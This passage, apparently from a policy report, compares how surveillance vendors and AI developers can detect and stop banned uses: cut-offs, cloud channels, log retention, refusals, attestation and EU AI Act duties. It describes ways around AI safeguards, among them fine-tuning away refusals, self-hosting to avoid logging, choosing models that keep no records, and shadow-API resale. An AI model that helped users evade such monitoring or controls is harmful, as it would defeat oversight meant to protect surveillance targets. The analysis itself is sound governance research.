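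AppLogic told The Globe and Mail that it was not aware of Geedge and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine. If so, ending the software licence could not have affected the machines. Niagara Networks told Amnesty that "oftentimes we do not know the end customers", Inkstick reports. Both statements are believable, and they describe the same weakness the chipmakers had in Xinjiang.

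Pakistan is good evidence for the claim, which vendors sometimes make, that if they refuse a customer, a less scrupulous rival will take the business. But that doesn't mean Sandvine should have stayed, because its departure made the government pay again. Media reports cited by Amnesty suggest that the government redirected an initial five billion rupees, about $17.9 million, from a technology research fund in November 2023. Geedge was expanding anyway and might in time have won Pakistan's business from Sandvine. It also sold to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar, where, according to The Globe and Mail, it provided censorship technology that its clients had not had before. The reused equipment is a stronger reason to refuse the first sale than to stay after it.

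### Cellebrite in Serbia, Russia, Jordan and Kenya

Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces UFED, a set of tools that extracts data from phones, often without the passcode. In December 2024 Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities had used the tools on the phones of a journalist and an activist and then installed spyware. On 16 December Cellebrite (2024) said it was investigating and might end its relationship with the agencies involved. Nine days later the Serbian authorities detained a student activist, and Amnesty later identified another case of abuse involving the student's phone.

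On 25 February 2025, Cellebrite announced that it was stopping "the relevant customers" from using its products for the time being. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) reported this as a halt to their use in Serbia. But Cellebrite did not name the customers and would not say whether the suspension was permanent, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

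In April, Serbia's interior ministry renewed its Cellebrite licences. *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia*, by the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation, cites Radio Free Europe reporting based on public procurement records. The ministry bought more than 30 licences, valid until mid-2026, from the Belgrade company MRG Import-Export under a four-year agreement it had put out to tender in 2022. Cellebrite may have suspended only particular units, changed its mind or failed to tell its reseller. The records don't show which, but the renewal would have been an easy opportunity to stop the ministry if Cellebrite had really meant to.

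Amnesty found that Serbia's police had originally received UFED as a donation from Norway's foreign ministry, delivered through a UN agency. Neither the ministry nor the agency could withdraw the tool by ending a contract, because the donation was already complete.

Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* found that Russian authorities kept using Cellebrite's tools after the company cancelled its contracts there. They extracted data from the iPhone of the activist Andrey Pivovarov and used it to prosecute him. Cellebrite says it has voluntarily stopped selling in more than 60 countries since 2020, but the Russian case suggests that police in some of them may still have the product.

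Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *Cellebrite cut off Serbia citing abuse of its phone unlocking tools* that Cellebrite cut off Serbia but dismissed later allegations about Jordan and Kenya. The quality of the evidence does not obviously explain the difference, at least for Jordan. Citizen Lab's *From Protest to Peril* used forensic examination of phones and court records to show that Jordan's security services had used Cellebrite's products against activists.

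### Which cut-offs ended the use

| Cut-off | Trigger | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandvine in Belarus, September 2020 | Press report of blocking during protests, and calls for a sanctions inquiry | Licence, updates and technical help | Equipment stayed usable; outages continued by unknown means |
| NSO, unnamed customers, December 2021 | Hacking of US officials | Access to Pegasus | Not public |
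| Sandvine in Pakistan, 2023 | Growing scrutiny | Sandvine's business there | Geedge took over, at first reusing Sandvine equipment |
| Sandvine in 56 countries, by end of 2025 | US listing, then new owners | Service to customers | Mostly unknown, since the company named only Egypt |
| Cellebrite in Serbia, February 2025 | Amnesty report | Use by "relevant customers" | Interior ministry renewed its licences in April |

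NSO's action is the most likely to have ended a customer's use of a product. Testimony in the WhatsApp case indicated that NSO's own systems install Pegasus and extract the data, so a customer whose access was cut off would quickly lose the use of it. The customer could still buy spyware from another company, and nobody can check what happened because NSO won't name the customers.

In Serbia, the suspension delayed the ministry by about two months at most, if it had any effect. In Belarus, the equipment remained after the licence ended, and the government had cruder ways to block the internet. Pakistan switched to a rival vendor and continued its censorship.

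A cut-off therefore seems to work best soon after delivery, when the customer still depends on the vendor and has not found a second supplier. Vendors tend to act much later, and to time the cut-off for reasons other than the breach itself. Sandvine had reports about Turkey and Egypt in 2018 but changed its business only after a government threatened its supplies and its investors replaced the owners. In 2020 its executives went from defending the Belarus deal to cancelling it in about a week, under pressure from the press, a senator and their own staff.

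Cellebrite has not explained why it treated Serbia differently. One possible reason is that the Serbian authorities used its tool to help plant spyware. This linked its products directly to spyware, which the company insists they are not. If so, Cellebrite acted because the misuse threatened what it tells other customers about the product, and the case in Jordan posed less business risk because police there had only copied activists' phones.

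## How frontier models reach users, and what the developer can see and stop in each channel

What an AI developer can find out about a breach of its usage policy, and whether it can cut off the user, depend mostly on the channel through which the user gets the model. Spyware companies and camera makers tend to deliver a product in one form, but an AI developer may offer the same model on its own website, on a cloud company's platform and inside a defence contractor's software at the same time. Even if the same usage policy applies in all three, the developer might be able to read the prompts (the requests users send to the model) on its own website and have no idea who is using the contractor's software.

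| Channel | Who signs with the final user | Whose policy applies | Who can see prompts, and for how long | Who can suspend access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer's | The developer, for as long as its terms allow | The developer |
| Cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company, alongside the developer's licence terms | The cloud company's and the developer's | On Bedrock, Amazon: up to 30 days for some models, normally nothing for others | The cloud company |
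| Integrator's product | The integrator | The integrator's, plus the developer's if the contract passes it on | The integrator, and perhaps the company hosting the model | The integrator for one user, the host for the whole product |
| Isolated or classified installation | A contractor or the developer | Terms negotiated for that customer | The customer | The customer |
| Open weights | Often nobody | The licence, if it restricts use | Whoever runs the model | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
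| Unofficial resale | The unofficial reseller, if anybody | Officially the developer's, though the user may never have accepted it | The reseller, and the developer if the request really reaches its model | The reseller, or the developer by closing the reseller's account |

Channels also combine. Two companies, Palantir and Amazon, stood between Anthropic and the US military.

### The developer's own service

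Someone who uses a model through the developer's website or its API (the interface that lets other software send requests to the model) has a contract with the developer, and the developer can check and record the requests. Blue Coat had neither this legal reach nor this visibility in Syria.

The developer may still be wrong about who the customer is. An account shows who registered and who pays, but a company in a forbidden country can register through a subsidiary somewhere else. Anthropic's terms bar the use of its services in certain regions, including China, for legal, regulatory and security reasons. In September 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that companies from those regions were still getting access. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate.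 This includes any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

Anthropic mainly argues that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. It also fears that such companies could use Claude to improve competing models, for example through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

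Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the block the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China, so the new part was the attention to ownership. The Decoder reported that the rule also applies to organisations that get Claude indirectly, and cited the Financial Times as saying that it could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba.

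A rule about ownership is easier to apply than a ban on surveillance because a developer can look up a customer's owners without reading any prompts. The US Entity List has the same advantage. But owners can hide behind companies registered in places that require little disclosure, as some of the spyware brokers did. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it checks who owns a customer. It can ask a large company for a list of shareholders while negotiating a contract, but a customer who signs up online, as Landasoft did with Microsoft, may not be asked for one.

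The 50 per cent threshold would also leave Anthropic to decide for itself whether a Chinese investor with 49 per cent controls a company. The rule shuts out companies that would probably never break the usage policy, such as a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that wants help with its invoices. It also doesn't stop a customer in a permitted country from using Claude to track dissidents, so regional and ownership limits can supplement a ban on surveillance but can't replace one.

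### Cloud platforms: what Amazon stores and who may read it

Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google's Vertex AI let organisations use several developers' models through a cloud account they may already have. A ministry that uses Claude on Bedrock has its account with Amazon and pays Amazon. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says that each developer on Bedrock keeps its own acceptable-use policy, while Amazon's own policy covers the whole platform. A ministry that uses models from three developers on Bedrock must therefore follow four policies.

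Amazon also does much of the enforcement. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or the developer's. If these find a possible breach, Amazon can email the customer to ask about its use. It can suspend access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks the rules or does not reply. Amazon can therefore cut off a silent customer without proving what it was doing, but a customer that replies with a plausible story is harder to deal with.

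How much evidence Amazon has at that point depends on the model:

- For Claude models older than Claude Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 4.8, it stores no prompts or answers, whatever setting the customer chooses.
- For OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight ones, it stores the traffic that its automated classifiers flag, for up to 30 days. Some customers can ask for an exemption.
- For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 it stores all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag.

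There is an exception for images that appear to show child sexual abuse, which Amazon may store, review and report for any model.

The arrangement for the newest Claude models has already changed once. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use them only if they chose a setting that, in AWS's words, instructed Amazon to "retain and share data with model providers". Amazon would then send their prompts and the answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and whose reviewers might read them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that this material had stayed with Amazon for all earlier models on Bedrock.

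Amazon has since dropped this. AWS's *Data retention* now lists the setting as "legacy" and states that Bedrock does not share customers' content with developers. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access to its newest models, but Amazon's staff carry it out. AWS gives no reason there for the change, though companies with confidential data had an obvious motive to object.

For a few months, Anthropic could see directly how cloud customers used its most capable models. Now it depends on Amazon to monitor that use. Amazon's reviewers have to interpret a policy that another company wrote and apply it to customers who pay Amazon. They may do this well, but Anthropic cannot read the stored prompts to check, and neither of the AWS documents commits Amazon to telling a developer when it finds a breach.

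Anthropic still decides which customers may use Claude on Bedrock without anyone storing their prompts, but it can't see what customers without an exemption do. Customers who qualify for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will store their traffic too, though it plans to let them keep that traffic in their own storage and encrypt it with their own keys.

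Thirty days of complete records could be especially helpful for detecting surveillance. A single request to translate a phone call looks the same whether it comes from a hospital or an intelligence unit, but a reviewer might be able to tell from a month of requests whose calls they are. An automated check of one request at a time would probably miss this. However, reviewers see only what the classifiers flag, so the full record helps only if the classifiers flag some of it or an outsider tells Amazon where to look, as The Guardian did for Microsoft in the Unit 8200 case.

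A customer who wants no record can choose a different model. Transcribing and translating intercepted calls does not require the newest model, since the Israeli military was reportedly doing it with Microsoft's AI long before Fable 5 existed. An organisation can also forbid storage across all its Bedrock accounts. Bedrock then refuses its requests to Fable 5 and 5.1, while Opus 4.8 keeps working and stores nothing for a reviewer to check. Honest customers will use this option too, since banks and hospitals have good reasons to avoid copies of their data.

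### Integrators' products and isolated installations

An integrator that builds a model into its own software usually serves many customers through one account with the developer or the cloud company. Whichever of them hosts the model sees all the customers' requests coming from that account. The integrator is much better placed to notice misuse because it knows its customers and what it built for them. But it earns money from them and may not want to report one of them to a supplier.

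There is some evidence that developers lose track of how their models are used when they reach users this way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. IBM and Writer, which sell models mainly to businesses, told the researchers that they lack key information from these customers about how much people use the models and for what. IBM had the highest score in the Index's history, so it is unlikely to be making an excuse for secrecy.

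Even the integrator may not know who is using its product. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project that used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to power programming tools. The company hosting the chatbot's model would have seen only requests from Chipotle's account.

If the host finds a breach, closing the integrator's account cuts off all of its customers, including those who followed the rules. Sandvine gave its customers long notice periods for a similar reason. A developer will probably first try to persuade the integrator to drop the offending customer. The contract determines whether the integrator has to do so. The "reasonable efforts" clause in Anthropic's 2024 terms for Vertex AI would have given Anthropic little basis for insisting.

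In an isolated installation, such as the US military's copies of Claude Gov, the developer has no connection to the running model, so it would rely on the customer or its contractor to report a breach.

The developer keeps some influence through training, because a model can learn to refuse certain requests and the copy will refuse them too. But training is a crude way to enforce a policy about purpose. The model often has only the request to go on, so it cannot tell whether a list of names is a guest list or a list of people to arrest. Military customers also object strongly to refusals, which the D.C. Circuit counted against Anthropic.

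A developer could also withhold newer versions. That may matter more for AI than for network equipment, since models improve quickly and a military customer will not want to fall behind its rivals. But it would do little to stop a use that the installed version already handles well, such as sorting intercepted messages.

### Open weights and their licences

Most popular open-weight models do not have a licence that restricts use. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 (21.2 per cent) came with an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4 per cent had permissive open-source licences. These let people use, change and pass on the model for almost any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice.

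The count leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the model descriptions on Hugging Face mention it. Including Qwen would raise the share of models with a policy to about 40 per cent. Excluding Qwen was probably right, because a user could read everything supplied with the model and still not know that Alibaba had forbidden anything.

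Permissive licences are hard to combine with usage policies. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source is the usual standard, does not accept licences that forbid particular fields of use. A developer that wants to call its model open source therefore can't ban surveillance in the licence. If it bans surveillance in a separate policy, a user can argue that the licence already permits it. Chae and colleagues add that US courts have often declined to enforce terms that people could find only by following a link. Meta avoids the conflict by releasing its Llama models under a custom licence that includes the usage policy.

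Licence restrictions often disappear when a model is built into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed models from Hugging Face into projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It found that 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5 per cent) broke the researchers' compatibility rules by dropping conditions in the model's licence. The researchers collected licence data on 1.6 million models, but this figure covers only 6,999 fairly popular ones that about 136,000 projects actually used.

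In most of these, 109,214, a project with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific one, the kind that usually restricts use. Only 0.4 per cent of projects using such models kept an AI-specific licence. A programmer who reads the finished application's licence will therefore rarely learn that some uses of the model inside it are forbidden.

The 35.5 per cent rate depends heavily on how one reads the licences. The rate was 3.2 per cent under the European Union's compatibility rules and 1.1 per cent under those of an earlier study. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably argue that the older rules miss restrictions peculiar to AI licences. But their own rules may count too much, because many applications contain only an instruction to download the model, so the user still gets it from Hugging Face under its original licence. The study compares licence labels in public code and does not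 show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose.

A follow-up study, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), suggests that carelessness explains much of the loss. Permissive licences require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice, yet even when a model came with both, only 5.75 per cent of the applications using it kept the notice. Programmers gain little by deleting the notice, so they probably just don't think about it. In addition, 95.8 per cent of the permissively labelled models did not include the full licence text in the first place.

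Hosted models have a similar mismatch. In a preliminary check, Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5 per cent of projects using commercial models through an API had permissive licences. The mismatch matters less for these projects because anyone who reuses the code still needs access to the hosted model, which the developer or cloud company can refuse.

Suppose a company is building a tool that searches social media for critics of a government. If the tool runs on a hosted model, the host receives the posts, the instructions for sorting them and the account details. If it runs on downloaded weights, the developer of those weights receives nothing. The company might still ask a hosted model to fix the tool's code or write its sales brochure, and that host could then learn about the surveillance tool even though it runs on another developer's model. The host could close the company's account,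 but the tool would keep running.

Developers' threat reports have the same limit. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, Anthropic published reports in March and August 2025 on real cases of Claude's misuse, how it detected them and how it responded. Such reports cover misuse that a developer detected on systems it could monitor. No developer can write a comparable report about models that users download, so a lack of reported cases does not mean that people misuse those models less.

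### Unofficial resale and repackaged free access

Developers generally forbid customers to resell access without permission. OpenAI warns that using or reselling its API in an unsupported country may lead to suspension, and Anthropic bars sales in unsupported regions. A market has grown up anyway, made up of services that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services sell indirect access to well-known models, including in places the developers exclude, and do not document where the answers come from.

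The researchers started with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 relied on a shadow API. By searching for the same web addresses elsewhere, they found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of those papers' authors worked in places such as China, where developers restrict access. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services, only one had a valid company registration, and four have since closed.

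A shadow API does not always supply the model it advertises. The team tested eight models on each of three popular services, comparing their answers with those from the official versions. Of the 24 combinations, 11 failed the identity test and another three differed substantially. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API but about 37 per cent through the shadow services. Harmfulness scores were somewhat below the official model's in some tests and nearly double in others.

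These tests cannot prove which model produced an answer, and the researchers do not extend the results to the other 14 services. The sample consists of academics who published their code. A security agency would be less open about its supplier, and nobody knows how many such customers there are.

A shadow API gets a customer in an excluded country around the regional limit only if it passes requests on to the real model. The developer then sees the prompts, but under the reseller's account, and closing that account cuts off everyone behind it until the reseller opens another. If the service secretly substitutes a different model, the regional limit still holds, though the customer doesn't know it. In that case the developer sees nothing, and any safeguards are those of the substitute.

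Hou and colleagues studied free access instead of paid resale. They found 513 open-source projects that turn the free versions of AI products into APIs for other software. The projects drew on 64 AI services, and 93 per cent of them dated from 2026. Terms were available for 62 of the services; 58 of those explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, and 50 restricted passing access on to others. Most of the services already have relevant rules, so the problem here is enforcement.

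The study counts projects rather than users or requests, and it leaves out paid subscriptions and developers' paid APIs. Ten projects received 89 per cent of the stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, so most of the others may have few users. About half of the projects used at least one of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. DeepSeek and Qwen also release open weights, which suggests many people want free computing more than escape from a usage policy. Still, the developer may mistake their requests for those of ordinary free users, and would have trouble tracing a forbidden use to the person behind it.

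### What developers publish about enforcement

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those. It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months and 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

The rise is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists only breaches of the Usage Policy as a reason for a ban, while the 2026 editions add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. Anthropic does not divide the total by reason or by channel. Most of the 11.4 million could be fake accounts opened in bulk, which would also explain why so few people appealed. The figure shows that Anthropic closes accounts on a large scale, but not whether it has ever closed one belonging to a police force, or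 how often Amazon suspended a Claude customer on Bedrock.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 items, five of which concern acceptable use. All 13 companies disclosed who may use their models and for what. The other three items cover how a company enforces its policy, how often it does so and whether the rules vary by region. Only Anthropic scored on all five. Meta scored on only the first two, so it received no credit for enforcement. That is consistent with Meta publishing open weights, since it can't close the account of someone who has downloaded a model.

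In 2024 OpenAI described a mix of human reviewers and automated systems, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. For the 2025 Index, Wan and colleagues found much less detail in the documentation for its o3 model, which mentioned that the model can refuse to generate an image if a prompt may break the rules. OpenAI may well have kept its reviewers, since the Index measures only what companies disclose.

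According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had also made the test harder, and 55 of the 100 items were new. A clearer sign of declining openness is that only 30 per cent of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Anthropic did not submit one, although it commented on the report that the researchers prepared for it.

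No company published detailed figures on how much people use its main model. Without those figures, outsiders cannot work out what share of use leads to a ban, or compare developers.

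## Ways to enforce frontier model policies downstream, judged by the evidence

Usage policies should be easier to enforce for hosted AI models than they have been for surveillance equipment. Sandvine's machines stayed in Minsk after the company withdrew from Belarus, but a customer who loses access to a hosted model keeps only the answers it has already received.

However, AI developers have a harder time than NSO picking out misuse. NSO had only about 60 customers to watch, and everyone who buys Pegasus wants to break into phones. More than a billion people use AI models, nearly all of them for ordinary purposes. Suppose a host has a million business accounts, 100 of which carry out forbidden surveillance, and its automated check catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The check will flag 90 guilty accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one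 in a hundred flagged accounts will deserve any action. These figures are invented, but every check for a rare kind of misuse has this problem.

Outsiders may also find less evidence of AI misuse than of spyware. Citizen Lab can recover traces of Pegasus from a victim's phone, but a model that sorts calls after an agency has intercepted them leaves nothing on the phone.

With open weights, the developer loses both advantages of hosting, because it can neither see how people use the model nor cut them off.

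### Multiplying the four questions

A vendor that fails on any one of legal reach, visibility, willingness and effect stops nothing, which suggests multiplying them:

chance that a breach is stopped = reach × visibility × willingness × effect

Each factor is a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Reach is the chance that the vendor has a right to act against whoever is breaking the rule. Visibility is the chance that a vendor with that right learns of the breach. Willingness is the chance that it then acts, and effect is the chance that its action ends the prohibited use.

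| Channel | Reach | Visibility | Willingness | Effect | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Integrator's product | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.038 |
| Isolated installation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0025 |

These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the factors, and the cases support only their rough order. Effect is no higher than 0.5 even on the developer's own service, because a customer who loses an account can open another or switch to a rival's model.

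The table is useful mainly for comparing remedies. Perfect contract wording would raise the integrator's reach from 0.8 to 1.0 and the overall chance from 0.038 to 0.048, a gain of at most 25 per cent. Doubling visibility from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the overall chance to 0.077. In an isolated installation, even perfect visibility would raise it only to 0.05, because the other three factors are also low.

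The formula has two weaknesses. Its factors can affect one another, since a vendor that doesn't want to lose a customer may avoid looking closely, so low willingness also lowers visibility. The formula also counts only breaches that a vendor stops after they begin, so it leaves out customers who obey from the start.

### What technical controls can do against a state

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty controls that could apply while a model is in use, drawing mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen, including usage records, account checks, output filters and suspension, already exist in some commercial form.

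Ansari then assessed how well each of the 20 controls would hold up against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against an ordinary user trying to misuse a model, but only three were adequate against a user with a state's resources. None was adequate against a state that operates the model itself. Seventeen were plainly inadequate against such a state, mostly because it can run the model on its own machines, where the provider can't log or filter its use.

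These are one researcher's judgements. A second person rated seven of the twenty controls for readiness and agreed exactly on five. Some results are odd. For example, one control is rated adequate against a moderately well-resourced operator but not against a weak one. The main finding is still convincing because it follows from who owns the machines.

It applies to states that host models themselves, though, and many government customers rent hosting instead. Despite its resources, Unit 8200 stored its recordings on Microsoft's Azure, so Microsoft could turn off the storage. A developer that cares about its restrictions therefore has a strong reason to keep police and intelligence customers on hosted services wherever their security rules allow.

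### Contract clauses and checks on buyers

Flow-down clauses take little effort to write and are worth including, but people stop passing them on when nobody checks. Google's licence for its Gemma open-weight models requires anyone who passes the model on to give each recipient a copy of the agreement. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 2 million models on Hugging Face, many of them adapted from others. When an adaptation's licence differed from the original model's, the change tended to be from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. The researchers suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

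The restrictions also vary in wording. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that organisations writing their own behavioural-use licences added, removed and reworded clauses, so two bans with the same heading may forbid different things.

A right to audit does more than a clause alone because it also lets the developer see more of how its model is used downstream. A developer could require integrators to keep a list of their government customers, report any complaint about one of them and open that customer's records on request. The nearest precedent is Milestone, which can audit its partners but not the police forces they supply. The main drawback is commercial, as integrators promise their customers confidentiality and some police forces will refuse to buy on these terms.

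Checks on resellers and customers take place before the sale. A host cannot interview every user, but it could contact the named user directly when someone buys through a reseller or orders large volumes for a police, intelligence or border agency.

The existing controls mostly establish who is paying. According to Ansari, OpenAI's customers move up its usage tiers by spending more, and the top tier requires $1,000, a negligible sum for a security agency. Anthropic collects identity documents in some circumstances. Ansari distinguishes these account checks from the full "know your customer" checks that regulators require of banks. Even a full check would not have helped in Poland, because the buyer was who it claimed to be.

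### Keeping logs and choosing who reads them

Storing prompts raises visibility more than any other measure, provided the records still exist when someone needs them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, although some customers can have their content excluded. Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models, including recent versions of Claude, according to Ansari.

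Microsoft announced the suspension 41 days after opening its second review of the Israeli military's use of Azure. If that review had depended on logs kept for 30 days, the earliest would have expired before it finished. Hosts could solve this cheaply by preserving an account's logs as soon as a credible complaint arrives, instead of keeping every account's logs for longer.

Somebody also has to read the flagged material, and a host's own reviewers work for a company that profits from the account. An independent monitor could read it instead and report only whether the use fits the policy. The host would pay the monitor but could not dismiss it for an unwelcome finding. This would mostly improve willingness, since a written finding from outside is hard to ignore. Raising willingness from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the integrator's result by half, to 0.058.

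The closest precedents are weaker than this. The Computerlinks settlement required three outside audits, but only after the goods had reached Syria. NSO's oversight committee had one independent director out of five members. Google's platform separately checks requests to Claude for child-abuse images, and Ansari points out that the model's developer cannot disable this check. But Google, like the developer, earns money from those customers.

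In an isolated installation, the monitor would need a security clearance and would probably have to be a government official, such as an agency's inspector general. Claude Gov already gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. The inspector could receive those scores and investigate the riskiest prompts without revealing secrets to the developer. This would help against a unit that breaks its own government's rules, but much less if the inspector reports to the people who ordered the misuse.

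### Refusals trained into the model

A model can refuse a request without anyone first noticing a breach. If refusals alone stop a breach with probability r, the overall chance of stopping it becomes r + (1 − r) × the result of the earlier formula. With r at only 0.1, the chance for an isolated installation rises about fortyfold, from 0.0025 to about 0.10. For models on a customer's own machines, training the model to refuse may therefore do more to stop breaches than the entire contract.

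Training has drawbacks, however. It remains a crude way to enforce a rule about purpose, and the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic.

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove refusals by fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples). Ansari cites experiments that did this. A separate filter on the host's servers still works after fine-tuning because the customer cannot reach it, so refusals work best combined with hosting.

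OpenAI's hosted Moderation API is a free, separate check that integrators must choose to use, while Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers. A contract that only says "use the provider's safety filters" could therefore leave the integrator to decide whether to use them.

### Expiring licences and attestation

When a model runs on the customer's own machines, the vendor can combine an expiring licence with attestation, in which the hardware proves what it is running. The developer delivers the weights encrypted. A protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, computes a digital fingerprint of the software and model loaded into it, and the chip signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built in.

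The developer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version. If both checks pass, it releases a key that unlocks the weights until a fixed date. A customer who has altered the model, or whose licence has ended, gets no new key. On a network with no outside connection, someone would have to carry the signed message out and the key back in.

Ansari expects this to be feasible for commercial models within two or three years. Google already sells protected computing environments and Nvidia supports them on two of its AI chips, but none of the four providers offers them through its model interface. Attestation would be only a partial defence against a state, which might compromise the keys or the checking system. It also proves only which model is running, not whose phone calls the model is reading.

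The nearest precedent is Geedge, whose censorship software reportedly stops working when the subscription ends. If expiry raised the effect in an isolated installation from 0.2 to 0.6, the illustrative result would triple to 0.0075, which is still tiny. Expiry becomes more useful if the vendor requires some evidence of proper use before renewing, such as a statement from the inspector. Otherwise the customer can just renew, as Serbia's interior ministry did after Cellebrite's suspension.

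Military buyers will object that a key could expire during a war, but an expiry date that both sides know from the start is much less threatening than a remote switch, and a government can insist on a long notice period. However, a court applying the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "deny" might still count an expiring key against the vendor.

### Reports from employees and outsiders

Outsiders exposed most of the known breaches, so reporting channels probably reveal more for the money than any technical measure. They work badly if the report goes to the wrong manager. The Institute for Human Rights and Business reports in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that some Microsoft engineers apparently knew the Azure data included raw intelligence. Executives later had to consider that staff in Israel might have concealed information during the first review. The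 Israeli subsidiary's general manager and other senior staff have since left, and Microsoft France now manages the subsidiary. A developer selling to a foreign ministry should therefore let employees report to someone outside its sales office in that country.

People affected by police use of AI usually cannot tell which company's model the police are using, which makes it harder to complain to the vendor. Governments could require integrators to publish the names of the models in the systems they sell to police, so that complaints reach a company that can act on them. A model's name reveals very little about an investigation, although police forces may argue that publishing it helps criminals.

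### What the EU AI Act adds

Legislation can bind people who never signed the vendor's terms. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, even if the company is based outside the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act calls such a company a *provider* and an organisation that uses a system a *deployer*.

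Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some practices, such as building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images, or using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The ban covers use as well as sale. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* argues that the ban reaches beyond providers, so a police force that uses a banned system breaks the law regardless of its agreement with the vendor.

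The Commission also expects vendors to write these bans into their terms and to guard against foreseeable misuse, even for general-purpose systems, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025).

A recent amendment goes further and bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. One part of the ban depends on whether the provider has taken "reasonable and adequate safety measures". Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists refusal training and prompt moderation among the measures discussed, and gives 2 December 2026 as the compliance deadline. A vendor cannot meet this test just by forbidding the use in its policy. Lawmakers could apply the same test to the banned forms of surveillance.

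Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an integrator that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. High-risk uses include many in policing and border control. The original provider must then hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing.

An exception applies if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It would be odd to make a vendor help with a use it forbids, but the exception also means a usage restriction can reduce the vendor's legal duties whether or not anyone obeys it, much as a no-transfer promise protected Blue Coat.

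Anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this requires developers of open-weight general-purpose models to sign agreements with integrators they may not know about.

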